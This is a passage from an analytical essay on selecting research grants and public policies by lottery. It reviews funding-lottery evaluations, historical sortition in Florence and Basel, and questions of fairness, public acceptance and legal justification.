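Ranking by panel mean beat the lottery at every budget, and its estimated gain was largest when selection was strictest. The intervals overlap too much to show that the gain grows as selection gets stricter, but there is no sign of the decline that a misleading score would produce. With a three-year window, the gain at the 10% budget was 11.08 points. Selecting by minority support did no better than chance, which suggests that a lone reviewer's enthusiasm was mostly noise.

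The study has four limits that matter here, besides the fact that the best rejected papers are only in the middle of the full ranking. One is that Wang's lottery included the weakest rejected papers, whereas funders that draw lots normally do so among proposals that have cleared a quality bar. The table allows a rough estimate of how a lottery with such a bar would perform. The 686 papers that the panel mean selected at the 10% budget averaged 6.63 points above the whole pool, so a random draw among them should also gain 6.63 points on average. Taking only the top 70 or so gained 10.69 points, so the draw would keep about three-fifths of that gain and lose about four points.

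Another problem is that Wang found no usable citation record for 30.2% of the papers. Under three assumptions about these papers, the panel mean's gain at the 10% budget ranged from 5.05 to 9.88 points, so the ranking of the rules looks fairly robust. But these assumptions don't cover every possibility, and a check of 150 unmatched papers left it unclear in most cases whether the paper had been published.

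Citations are also only a proxy for quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that researchers cite papers that support their own case, that striking results attract more citations than equally relevant null results, and that even some papers with over 1,000 citations don't hold up. If reviewers and later readers both overrate fashionable topics, scores will correlate with citations because of fashion, which will make the scores appear to predict quality.

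Finally, the average citation percentile is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If one of the 70 papers selected at the smallest budget turned out to be dangerous, its citation percentile might well be high. Even if the analysis lowered it from the 100th percentile to zero, the group's average would fall by only 1.4 points.

### Finding out for policies

In these studies, results near the top of the ranking either keep improving, as at NIH, or level off, as among accepted NeurIPS papers. None found that results get worse. For ordinary research funding, the evidence therefore supports a lottery at most as a low-effort way to choose among proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart. At NIH, even that would probably lead to somewhat worse results at the very top.

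Public policies could still be different, since a bad policy can do far more damage than a failed grant. To test its own scores, a government would have to keep the forecasts for every proposal, including those it rejected, and later measure the results in the same units, including all damage. Someone other than the original forecasters should measure the results, because otherwise the forecasts and measurements may share the same mistakes.

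A government would also need to adopt some proposals at random. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test of peer review would have to fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications. A government could hardly adopt its worst proposals for an experiment, but it could draw at random from those that meet its quality standard and carry them out as proposed. This would show whether results decline near the top of the eligible pool, though not whether the standard was set at the right level.

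The test would also be slow. If 10% of top-ranked schemes did serious harm, compared with 2% of other eligible ones, an analyst would need about 140 outcomes from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A transport ministry that completes 30 road schemes a year would take about ten years to collect those 280 outcomes.

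## What happened when research funders drew lots

Research funders have selected some projects at random since 2013. A government would have to do the same to test its own scores, but the funders had other reasons. Some wanted to save reviewers' time or treat applicants more equally, and several hoped to fund unusual projects that an ordinary panel would reject. Researchers evaluating these lotteries have therefore mostly studied who applies, who wins and what the winners publish, and have learned very little about harm.

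### New Zealand's randomized trial of funding

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support ideas that could transform a field. Each grant was worth NZ$150,000 over three years (Barnett, 2025, *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*). Reviewers answered yes or no on whether the research was potentially transformative and whether the proposal was exploratory but viable. A proposal entered the draw if most reviewers answered yes to both.

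Because chance decided who got the money, the scheme doubled as a randomized trial. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) compared winners and losers of the draw, 88 researchers in all, over an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The results are therefore consistent with a grant cutting a researcher's publications by a third or raising them by almost 40%. HERC, the health economics center at Oxford, quotes Philip Clarke, one of its researchers who took part, as calling the results inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

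The trial measured the effect of receiving a grant. Winners were drawn by lot from proposals that had met the same standard, so their proposals were as good as the losers' on average, and any later difference between the groups would come from the grant or from chance. The trial can't show whether the council chose well, because it left out the proposals that reviewers had rejected and the council had picked none of the winners by rank. The ratio could be near 1 whether the proposals in the pool were brilliant or mediocre.

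To test the reviewers' judgment, someone would have to compare the winners, for example by checking whether proposals that every reviewer approved did better than those that barely got a majority. A lottery is good for this because it picks winners regardless of how many votes they got. But the New Zealand trial had far too few winners to settle the question.

### The British Academy's small grants

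The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its small research grants since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, the academy wanted a simple, transparent process that would reduce assessors' work and leave less room for unconscious bias. It did not list funding riskier research among its aims.

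Applications for the British Academy's small grants rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 after it switched to partial randomisation. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship programs to see whether the rise would have happened anyway. They found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose in every group they studied, most sharply among Asian and British Asian researchers. If the number of awards is fixed, a rise from 600 to 1,100 applications nearly halves each applicant's chance.

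The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage also rose, from 11% before the lottery to 17% afterwards, while their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. Most of the rise in their share of awards came from the rise in applications. If the ratio between the two shares had stayed the same, they would have won about 16% of awards. A fair draw gives every entry the same chance, so the gap between 19% and 17% must come from the quality check or from luck. The share of awards going to researchers based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or with no institution, rose only from 85% to 87%.

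The academy has extended the trial to 2028. Its vice-president Margot Finn said that the grants last up to two years, so a three-year trial was too short to collect all the data on results. So far, the trial has shown that a lottery can change who applies, but not whether the research is better or worse.

### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 to support radically new research that its ordinary grants would probably miss. It tells applicants that the "courage to fail" is part of the program. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, report that the fund supported 107 of 1,135 applications in five calls, or about 9%. The grants last two years, and most are worth around €150,000 to €180,000.

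The applications are anonymous. Two members of the fund's board score each one from 1 to 5 for its potential to transform a field and for the suitability of its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of roughly 220 did. Jury members may also take up a lower-scoring proposal, and the fund flags those on which the two board members differed by more than two points. The jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and declares others worthy of funding. The board then uses sealed letters to draw about the same number of winners from this second group. Applicants never learn whether they won outright or by lot.

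This is a three-tier lottery with about half its places in the top tier, so a harmful proposal that impressed the jury would be certain to win.

Vingre and colleagues studied how applicants' earlier publications related to their chances of funding. Outside the lottery, applicants whose papers combined unusual mixes of disciplines did slightly worse, with a 2-point drop in the chance of funding for an increase of one standard deviation in this measure. Among proposals in the lottery, the same increase went with a 10.5-point rise, and an increase of one standard deviation in past citation impact went with a 15.8-point drop. They conclude that the lottery makes decisions depend less on past citations and more on novelty.

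Only the first half of this conclusion can be an effect of the draw. A fair draw gives every proposal the same chance, whatever its author has published, so it can remove an advantage that highly cited researchers have but can't favor novel ones. If the draw was fair, the lottery winners were more novel than the losers by luck or because of how Vingre and colleagues put their sample together. An increase of one standard deviation in a measure of how far applicants' papers had displaced earlier work went with a 53-point rise in the chance of winning. That is hard to believe and suggests there were few cases. Vingre and colleagues themselves call the lottery results indicative, because few applications reached the draw.

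They also found that the results of 1000 Ideas projects varied more than those of ordinary FWF grants. The table shows the standard deviation of citation impact after the funding decision, adjusted for each researcher's usual level and for general trends.

| Program | Funded applicants | Unfunded applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary project grants | 2.45 | 2.52 |

Among funded applicants, the spread in results was 23% larger in 1000 Ideas than in the other program. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the program, because the difference was statistically significant only among funded applicants. But the results of rejected applicants to 1000 Ideas varied almost as much, so it seems more likely that the program attracts people whose results vary a lot. The figures also combine the jury's outright choices with the lottery winners, so they can't isolate the effect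 of the draw.

Of the 56 awardees who answered, 21% said a major approach or hypothesis had not worked out. Vingre, the evaluation's lead author, later put the figure at around a quarter in *Funding high-risk research*. Another 45% said their project was still running, so the rate among finished projects was closer to four in ten. Many awardees said they had learned something useful anyway. In one successful project, on cerebral malaria, switching off a single gene raised the survival of infected mice from 0% to 100%.

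These findings and the applicants' own views of the risk both fit a program that looks for high-risk ideas. Among those funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the jury avoided risk.

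Gross and Bergstrom's contest model predicts that a draw reduces the work that goes into proposals. In the Austrian survey, few applicants said the lottery had affected how long they spent on theirs, but only 60% of awardees and 48% of unfunded applicants said they had known about it when they applied. Vingre and colleagues also cite a survey of applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, in which 75% said the lottery hadn't changed the time they spent. Applicants may not remember their hours accurately, but there is little evidence so far that a draw after a full application saves them much work.

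In its response to the evaluation, the FWF kept the lottery as an option rather than a fixed rule. It will set criteria in advance for when to use the lottery and report on them afterwards, which should keep the FWF from skipping the draw whenever it likes the top proposals.

### Choosing some winners and drawing others

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation ran a similar scheme called "Experiment!". In *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, Röbbecke and Simon (2023) describe it as a response to reviewers who avoid risk, have too much to read and tend to favor people who already have grants. According to the foundation's guidance, quoted by Vingre and colleagues, it drew 15 to 20 winners by lot from the applications that met its quality criteria, and the jury chose the same number from that pool. The foundation reports that early-career researchers were more likely to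 benefit from the partly random procedure. Because women make up a larger share of early-career researchers than of professors, the share of women among grantees also rose.

This design could directly test whether a jury's favorites turn out better or worse than other good proposals. Both groups of winners come from one pool, get the same kind of grant and don't know how they were chosen. Mutz and Daniel (2023) have proposed a way to evaluate the effects of the foundation's lottery after the fact. Vingre and colleagues could have compared the two groups in Austria, but they would have learned little from 107 projects, many of them unfinished.

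The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties around the funding line. There seems to be no published study of how its lottery winners fared.

In a University of Leeds scheme described by Davies and Ingram in *Sceptics and champions*, a draw decided only one of 12 awards. The university called for projects to improve its research culture and received 32 applications. It funded five follow-ups to earlier projects without a draw. Among 26 new applications, six met all six yes-or-no criteria and were also funded without a draw. Another six missed exactly one of the optional criteria and entered a draw for the remaining money, which was enough for one of them.

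The Leeds team also planned to rerun the draw if the first result favored a privileged group. The aim is understandable, since a single small draw can easily produce a lopsided result. But a rule for redrawing changes the odds and gives whoever applies it some influence over the outcome. A city that wanted the protection of a lottery would have to define unacceptable results precisely beforehand and include the redraws when calculating each proposal's chance.

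### A lottery before peer review

Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, draws lots before anyone reviews a proposal. Its Freiraum program, designed to keep the cost of allocating money low, supports new ideas in university teaching with up to €400,000 each. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the program in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*.

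In 2024, the foundation received 6,033 expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters, and 5,792 were eligible. Eligibility depended only on formal criteria, and the foundation excluded near-identical entries from the same group. It drew 500 eligible entries at random, so each had about a 9% chance. The winners could then write a full proposal, and 461 did. Reviewers scored these, and a committee funded 152. Overall, an eligible applicant had a 2.6% chance of a grant.

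Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.19 million in people's time, compared with €13.13 million if everyone who seemed willing had written a full proposal. The second figure is based on what applicants said they would have done. On average, applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on a 1,500-character expression of interest and 72 hours on a full proposal. If those averages hold for everyone, the expressions of interest took about 65,000 hours in total and the full proposals about 33,000.

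Women made up 40.8% of applicants and 38.0% of grantees in 2022, when the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive. In 2024, when it used a lottery, they made up 45.1% of applicants and 47.4% of grantees. The comparison reflects the old system as much as the new one, since a race to submit may put off people with little free time. Luebber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which assume that the lottery couldn't have reduced women's share. Under the more usual two-sided test, the increase among grantees would not be statistically significant.

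The researchers studying the lottery weren't allowed to read the proposals, so they couldn't judge their quality, though reviewers said the quality was about what they had expected. The obvious objection is that the draw discards 91% of ideas unread, including the best. In Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025), study co-author Sören Krach accepts that a lottery can miss great ideas, and Luebber replies that there is hardly any evidence that other systems find them more reliably.

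This design capped every proposal's chance of a grant at 500 in 5,792, however much the reviewers liked it. The foundation wasn't looking for this cap, but it is an advantage for an institution worried about hidden harm. The cap is 3.3 times a proposal's chance in a draw from the whole pool, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with a selection share of 30%. The average score of the funded proposals should also be about the same as with that quantilizer, because the committee took roughly the best 30% of a random sample. To use the quantilizer instead, the foundation would have had to review all 5,792 proposals and then draw 152 from the best 1,760 or so.

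### Seeking outliers and avoiding them

Most of the funders that wanted riskier research were worried about proposals being scored too low. Reviewers may undervalue an idea because nothing like it has worked before. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) explains that random allocation helps in models of science funding because it lets funders explore more of the possible projects, though it makes less use of what experts already know. The paper also cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggesting that reviewers' judgments of unfamiliar work are biased rather than merely noisier. Averaging more reviews wouldn't correct such a bias, but drawing lots can stop it from deciding the outcome.

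Quantilization is meant to guard against overestimated scores, so it avoids outliers, whereas 1000 Ideas is meant to find them. Both can use the same random number generator, so the effect depends on which proposals a funder or city lets into the draw.

Suppose a funder can adopt one of 100 proposals. Eighty are ordinary and worth 10 units each. Ten are long shots, each with a one-in-ten chance of being worth 300 and otherwise worth nothing. The last ten are hazardous, each with a nine-in-ten chance of being worth 10 and a one-in-ten chance of doing 300 units of damage. Reviewers score the hazardous proposals highest, because they overlook the danger, and the long shots lowest. The last column of the table shows the results if a hazardous project that goes wrong is worth nothing instead of doing damage.

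| Who enters the draw | Chance of a breakthrough | Chance of a disaster | Expected value | Expected value if failure does no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draw, top-ranked proposal wins | 0% | 10% | −21 | 9 |
| The 90 with the highest scores | 0% | 1.1% | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| All 100 | 1% | 1% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| The 20 unusual ones | 5% | 5% | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| The 90 that pass a perfect check for danger | 1.1% | 0% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
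| The ten unusual ones that pass the check | 10% | 0% | 30 | 30 |

A draw from the 90 highest scores works like a quantilizer. It cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to about 1%, but it also removes every long shot. Compared with a draw from all 100, a draw from the 20 unusual proposals is five times as likely to produce a breakthrough, but also five times as likely to produce a disaster. Without a check for danger, drawing from the unusual proposals is the best of the draws if failure does no damage and the worst if it does.

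The bars that funders use are closest to the one that admits unusual proposals. New Zealand's reviewers asked whether research was viable and could be transformative. The Austrian board asks about transformative potential and the soundness of the approach, and one member told the evaluators that it funds a risky idea "because the payoff is big". Neither set of criteria covers the damage a project could do if it worked as planned. Ethics committees and safety rules usually handle that separately, and it hardly matters for most research. But if a city copied both a funder's lottery and its bar, it could fill the draw with its most dangerous proposals.

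Calling for bold ideas also changes what people propose. In Austria, 48% of awardees and 44% of unfunded applicants said the call had inspired an entirely new idea. An institution that advertises for radical proposals therefore can't rely on its past record to judge how many dangerous ones it will receive.

The amount of protection also differs between schemes. At the British Academy, 60% of applications clear the bar, so the lottery makes a proposal at most 1.7 times as likely to win as it would be in a draw from all applications. In Austria, a proposal that the jury funds outright is almost 11 times as likely to win as it would be in such a draw. The Austrian program, which is the most willing to fund unusual projects, therefore sets the loosest limit on how much any one project's chances can rise.

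No scheme found so far has tested whether a draw avoids disastrous selections. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), an overview from a coalition that promotes reform of research assessment, describes the effects of funding lotteries in general as "largely unknown". The existing evaluations couldn't have detected such a benefit, because they measure results mainly in publications and citations, which don't measure harm, and cover too few projects. Even if none of the 107 Austrian projects did harm, the true rate of harmful projects could still be almost 3%.

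## Choosing public policy by lot: precedents, fairness and consent

A funder that draws 100 grants from a large pool in which a fifth of the proposals are bad will usually fund between 12 and 28 bad ones. A city that draws a single policy from a similar pool either avoids the harm entirely or suffers all of it, and it makes too few draws for the good results to offset the bad ones. Each further draw also raises the chance of at least one serious mistake. A failed grant ends after two or three years, but a city that sells its water company or builds over a park may never be able to reverse the decision.

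Policy lotteries also differ from funding lotteries in consent. Researchers choose to enter a funding lottery and can apply elsewhere if they dislike it, but residents have to live with whatever policy the city draws, even if they opposed every proposal in the pool.

A draw also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what goes into it. Suppose an official favors one of the city's ten eligible proposals, which has a 10% chance in a fair draw. If the official finds grounds to disqualify eight of the others, that chance rises to 50%, and the draw itself will still look fair to everyone watching. (Sponsors can get a similar advantage by flooding the pool with copies.)

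No government seems to have regularly chosen its policies by lot. The closest precedents are cities that chose their officials by lot from a list of approved candidates.

### Florence

The Republic of Florence filled about 150 political positions a year by both voting and chance. Under a reform of 1328, the city periodically reviewed which men were eligible for the highest offices, put the approved names into purses, and drew from the purses to fill each post (chronology, Brown University Library). *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows the leather purses for a drawing in 1431, along with name slips rolled up and tied. One slip bears the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who at 19 was too young to serve. His name was drawn for one of the highest offices only once, in 1472, and he didn't take his seat.

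Florence could tolerate an unlucky draw because terms were short. The priors, who headed the government, served only two months. Critics complained that the system regularly gave power to men without experience or ability and removed them before they could learn. A city could imitate the short terms by making every drawn policy expire unless the council renews it. This would work for a subsidy but not for a dam, which would still be there after its authorization expired.

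The lottery rotated power among the leading families until the Medici took control of it in the mid-fifteenth century, according to research cited in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025). The Medici kept the draw but controlled the officials who filled the purses, and those officials could put in so few names that the draw had little effect on who was chosen.

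### Basel

In seventeenth-century Basel, a council of 64 members ran the city's daily business. Members usually served for life, and when one died, the others chose a successor by open vote. By 1666, the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important posts. Bribery was common. In Zurich, which had a similar system, the council's scribe claimed in 1713 that a seat cost between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds in bribes.

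Basel first tried to make bribery less reliable. From 1688, councillors voted in secret, and a random third of them had to sit out each election. A bribe then had only a two-in-three chance of buying a vote that counted, so each counted vote cost the briber 50% more on average. Geweke and Rost report that the reform often just made corruption more expensive.

In 1718, the city adopted a stronger procedure:

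1. Chance excluded between half and two-thirds of the voters.
2. The remaining voters drew numbered ballots that divided them into three groups.
3. Each group elected one candidate to a shortlist.
4. A draw picked the winner from the three candidates.

In 1740, the city raised the number of groups and candidates to six. A family that bought a place on the shortlist now had only a one-in-six chance of winning the office.

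This precedent comes closest to quantilization. Votes were a proxy for a candidate's fitness, and bribes raised the vote counts of the people most determined to win, so the errors were concentrated among the candidates with the most votes. The draw capped each shortlisted candidate's chance of winning, whether or not the city knew who had paid bribes.

Geweke and Rost collected data on 1,202 politicians in Basel and in Zurich, whose great council had discussed lotteries and rejected them. After 1718, families shared the seats on Basel's councils more evenly than on Zurich's. Merchants became better represented on Basel's secret council, the 13 men who in effect governed the city, and people living on investments and property became less so. Trade and trade taxes per head also rose in Basel compared with Zurich. Infrastructure spending rose too, but only after 1740, and Geweke and Rost are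 more cautious about this result because the two cities may already have been diverging.

*Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest* (Doehne and Rost, 2026) examines entry-level political offices, using records of 22,017 male citizens of Basel and the families they married into. As the number of citizens grew, being born into the right family, marrying into one or having close ties to several became a better predictor of who got an office, but these connections stopped mattering under the lottery.

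The evidence on favoritism is fairly convincing, since it would be surprising if drawing from a shortlist had no effect on favoritism. The evidence on prosperity is weaker. It comes from only two cities, and Basel chose its reform after a revolt in 1691 gave its larger council the power to pass laws. Zurich responded to an uprising in 1713 by banning members of its small council from running a trading business. This may have driven merchants out of politics, which would make Basel's lottery look better than it was. Basel also granted citizenship to 1,643 people between 1696 and 1798, while Zurich granted it to two in the entire eighteenth century.

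Merchants also gained because fewer people tried to make a career in government once offices depended on luck, an effect that had little to do with bribery. Craftsmen's chances of reaching the top did not improve. Neither study can show whether the men who won the draw governed better than those the councillors would have chosen.

The University of Basel started with a much weaker rule. Füssel (2010), in *Präzedenzen, Promotionen und Patrone*, describes it as one of the most striking examples in central Europe of a university run by families. In about 1666, reportedly, only one professor was not related to all the others. Under the 1688 procedure, electors chose three candidates by secret ballot, and each candidate's relatives had to withdraw. A third of the electors were then excluded at random before the final vote, but lots decided the result only in a tie. Füssel concludes that such procedures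 could do little against the families' dominance. In the eighteenth century, the university went further and filled vacant chairs by lot from a list of three, according to Osterloh and Frey (2019), in *Dealing With Randomness*.

### Committees and contracts

France used lots for something closer to policy when, in the late nineteenth century, its Chamber of Deputies divided its members into groups at random and had each group elect some of the budget committee. Parties took control of the appointments in 1910. Cirone and Van Coppenolle, in *Bridging the Gap*, studied deputies from 1877 to 1914 and found that the lottery brought young, skilled, middle-class deputies onto the committee in place of influential elites. It changed who wrote the budget, but the committee still argued about the contents in the usual way.

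Lotteries for public contracts are even closer to choosing policy by lot, because the winning bid determines what the public gets, such as which bridge is built. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2026), in *Can lotteries improve procurement outcomes?*, argue that governments should have lotteries available where weak institutions repeatedly produce bad awards. As in Basel, the concern is that someone has corrupted the ranking, and a draw reduces the benefit of being ranked first.

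### Proposals for drawing laws

In 2011, the legal scholars Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin proposed randomizing laws to learn which ones work. Manski summarizes their case as the familiar statistical argument for randomized experiments. A government might apply a new disclosure rule to a random half of firms, keep the old rule for the rest, and compare the two groups a few years later. The legislature could then adopt the better rule for everyone.

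Officials learn much less from a draw that picks one policy for a whole city, because nobody lives under the alternative. If the economy improves afterwards, they can't tell whether the policy helped.

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several co-authors instead use chance in voting rules meant to stop a majority from always getting its way. In one of the simplest, which Heitzig designed with Forest Simmons, each voter names a favorite option and a compromise. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise, the organizers draw one ballot at random and adopt that voter's favorite.

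Suppose 55 of 100 residents want a stadium and 45 want a library. Each resident values their favorite at 100, the other side's favorite at 0, and a community center at 80. A majority vote would produce the stadium. Under Heitzig and Simmons's rule, a stadium supporter who blocks the community center gives up a certain 80 for a 55% chance of 100, which is worth 55 on average. A library supporter who blocks it gets an average of 45. Both sides therefore have good reason to name the community center, and the draw never takes place.

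A single stubborn voter can force a random draw under this rule. Heitzig and co-authors have since designed rules that work with partial agreement. In one of them, the organizers pick a voter at random and, from the options this voter approves, adopt the one with the most approvals overall. Popular compromises therefore have the best chance, but a large minority still has some chance of getting an option it approves.

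These rules do little to protect against hidden harm. If all voters trust the same mistaken forecast, they may all approve the same harmful plan, which is then certain to win. A quantilizer would limit that plan's chance of being chosen, however popular it was.

The purposes of the various schemes differ as follows.

| Scheme | What chance decides | Who controls entry | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
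| Florence, from 1328 | Which approved man takes office | Officials who fill the purses | Rotating power |
| Basel, from 1718 | Which shortlisted candidate takes office | Random groups of voters | Limiting the effect of bribes |
| French budget committee, until 1910 | Which deputies vote together | The deputies themselves | Preventing capture by factions |
| Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin | Who lives under which rule | Legislature or agency | Learning |
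| Heitzig and co-authors | Whose ballot counts if there is no consensus | Voters | Sharing power |
| Manski's random approval | Which applications succeed | Regulator | Limiting error, learning and deterrence |

Only Basel's lottery and Manski's proposal were meant to limit the damage from mistaken choices. Manski's regulator is unsure whether a whole class of similar applications is good or bad, but has no reason to think the best-looking ones are the most dangerous. None of these schemes was designed to guard against policies that are forecast to do well because the analysts missed something.

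### Good reasons and bad reasons

The political scientist Peter Stone argues that a lottery is valuable because it keeps reasons out of a decision. Officials who must draw lots can't favor a proposal because its sponsor is a cousin or a donor. But Stone also thinks a lottery needs justification. *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries* (Zwick, 2021) quotes him as writing that a draw is not impartial if there are "relevant differences between claimants".

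Zwick, who studies university admissions, objects that a draw is as blind to talent as it is to wealth and connections. Basel is a famous example. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli welcomed the city's new lottery in 1718, hoping it would end abuses in elections. A few years later, his son Daniel applied for two professorships at the university, one in anatomy and botany and the other in logic, and lost both in the draw. MacTutor's *Daniel Bernoulli* recounts that he took a post in St Petersburg, where he did much of his pioneering work on the physics of fluids. He also won the grand prize of the Paris Academy ten times. In one sense, the lottery had worked as intended, since it had denied a job to a member of a powerful academic family, but it couldn't take into account that he deserved the job.

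The forecasts for the city's ten best proposals range from 20 down to 13. If the city trusts those forecasts, the differences between them are relevant, and Stone's argument gives it no reason to draw lots. The case for quantilizing is that the city can't tell the good reasons behind a high forecast from the errors, not that drawing lots is fair.

A draw also removes bad reasons only from the final step. Zwick points out that supporters of admissions lotteries nearly always want a minimum standard, and some also want extra tickets for certain applicants or guaranteed places for the best. Zwick used national data from 2004 to simulate a lottery among applicants with test scores in the top 10%. Only 2.5% of the students selected came from underrepresented ethnic groups, and 6.6% from the poorer half of the socioeconomic distribution. The score cutoff had already largely determined the outcome.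 In the same way, if a city's forecasts ignore costs that fall on tenants, proposals that hurt tenants will fill the eligible pool, and a fair draw will pick one of them.

The other common objection is that a draw makes it less clear who is responsible. If the chosen policy goes wrong, council members can blame bad luck. They could also blame a forecasting model if they had adopted the top-ranked proposal, but a random draw is a better excuse. The city could reduce this problem by making the council vote on each eligible proposal before the draw, so that every member is on record as willing to adopt it. Members might then reject anything unusual, which would make the pool safer but more conventional. They would also still approve proposals whose harm they hadn't noticed.

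### Whether policies have claims

The philosopher John Broome gives the best-known account of why a lottery can be fair. He calls a reason for giving a person something a *claim* if the person is owed it, and he argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital can't satisfy both, but a draw at least gives each of them an equal chance. *Lottery or triage?* notes that some places in the United States distributed vaccines by lottery among people in the same priority group during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some philosophers doubt that fairness ever requires a lottery in such cases, though they may accept one for practical reasons.

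A road scheme isn't owed anything. Its sponsor is owed an honest assessment under the published rules, but probably not an equal chance of deciding how everyone else will live. The people the policy will affect have the strongest claims, and giving each proposal an equal chance doesn't give those people equal chances.

Fairness to residents and protection against a bad forecast can require different draws. Suppose half the city's residents live north of the river and half live south, and nine of the ten eligible proposals benefit the north while one benefits the south. A uniform draw gives the southern proposal a 10% chance of adoption. The city could make this fairer by tossing a coin to choose a side and then drawing from that side's proposals, but the southern proposal would then have a 50% chance. If that proposal carried all 100 units of hidden harm in the pool, the expected harm would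 rise from 10 units to 50.

Osterloh and Frey suggest that random selection can also keep a divided society stable. A group that is out of power today has a real chance next time, so it has less reason to feel permanently oppressed. This seems plausible for offices that fall vacant every few months. It's much less comforting when the city makes this kind of decision once in a generation. For yearly decisions, the north and south could take turns instead of drawing lots.

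### What people accept

The most direct evidence comes from people who have entered a lottery. New Zealand's health research funder surveyed applicants for its randomized grants, and 126 of the 325 it invited replied. Barnett reports that 63% considered randomization acceptable and 25% were against it. With so few replies, support among similar applicants could be anywhere from about 55% to 71%. Researchers who had won money in the draw were more favorable. Support fell to 40% for using a lottery for other types of grant, with 37% against.

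Several applicants attached conditions. They preferred a three-tier lottery, in which the funder would first exclude ineligible applications and fund outstanding ones, so that the draw would be among true equals.

People who haven't agreed to a lottery can be much less tolerant of it. Zwick describes how the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign used a lottery in 1970 to admit some of its new liberal arts and sciences students. The university rejected more than 800 applicants, including some of the best students at their high schools. One mother complained that her family hadn't known there would be a lottery. People were so angry that the university canceled the results and admitted everyone. A city couldn't satisfy its critics this way, because it can't adopt all ten proposals.

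In a national vote in November 2021, about 68% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to choose the country's top judges by lot from a vetted list. Just before the vote, Frey, Osterloh and Rost had argued in *Die Rationalität des qualifizierten Losverfahrens* (2021) that the draw would help find excellent candidates and make their selection more legitimate. The result is probably the best evidence of what a general public thinks about drawing lots for an important public decision, although some people may have voted no because they wanted parliament to keep choosing the judges.

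Psychological experiments suggest that self-interest isn't the only reason for the resistance. Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen (2010) gave people dilemmas in which no argument clearly favored either option. Participants often agreed the two sides were evenly matched and still thought it wrong to toss a coin. They objected most in matters of life and death, even when they thought both people should have the same chance of survival. They disliked tossing an actual coin more than the general idea of random selection. They were more willing to accept a random draw if it would prevent favoritism.

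Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found a related pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them either on the doctors' ID badges or on posters. Participants generally thought it appropriate to introduce either measure for everyone, but many objected when the director assigned patients at random to one or the other to find out which saved more lives. They may have objected to experimenting on people, which a city would not be doing if it drew one policy for everyone. Still, the studies show that people can accept two policies separately and object to letting chance choose between them.

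People who object to a lottery may dislike the unpredictable result or the visible use of chance. *Rituals of Reason* (2025) has a good design for testing which it is. Participants choose whether to give a reward to half of their group by an open lottery or by another procedure that is just as unpredictable. If people prefer the other procedure, a city may be under pressure to disguise its draw as an elaborate evaluation, which would cost more and make the odds harder to check.

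No published survey seems to have asked people about drawing a binding policy by lot from a vetted pool because the highest forecast may be wrong. The wording of the question would probably affect the answers a lot, since the same rule could be described as "The council will pick your transport plan at random" or "no plan can win just by having the most optimistic forecast." A good survey would also ask people to imagine that the drawn policy had failed, since support from people who expect success won't help a council much after a disaster.

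### The duty to give reasons

A public authority often has to explain its decisions, which is harder when it chooses at random. In the United States, a court can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Manski points out that courts usually examine one action at a time. If an agency approves one application at random and rejects another just like it, the rejection looks arbitrary when reviewed alone, even if the agency has good reasons for approving a fixed share of such applications.

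This defense is weaker for a single policy. Manski's regulator can point to hundreds of approvals and rejections that together limit its errors, but a city would have only one decision to show the court. The city would therefore have to defend the rule itself, for example with records showing that its highest forecasts had often been badly wrong.

However, a single policy for everyone is easier to defend on grounds of equal treatment. Manski says that people often object to giving similar applicants different results. Random approval treats them equally before the draw but not after it. Democratic societies usually expect equal treatment afterwards too. For example, people with the same income and deductions pay the same tax. Exceptions include random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft. If a city draws one policy, all its residents live under the same rule, even though some gain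 more from it than others.

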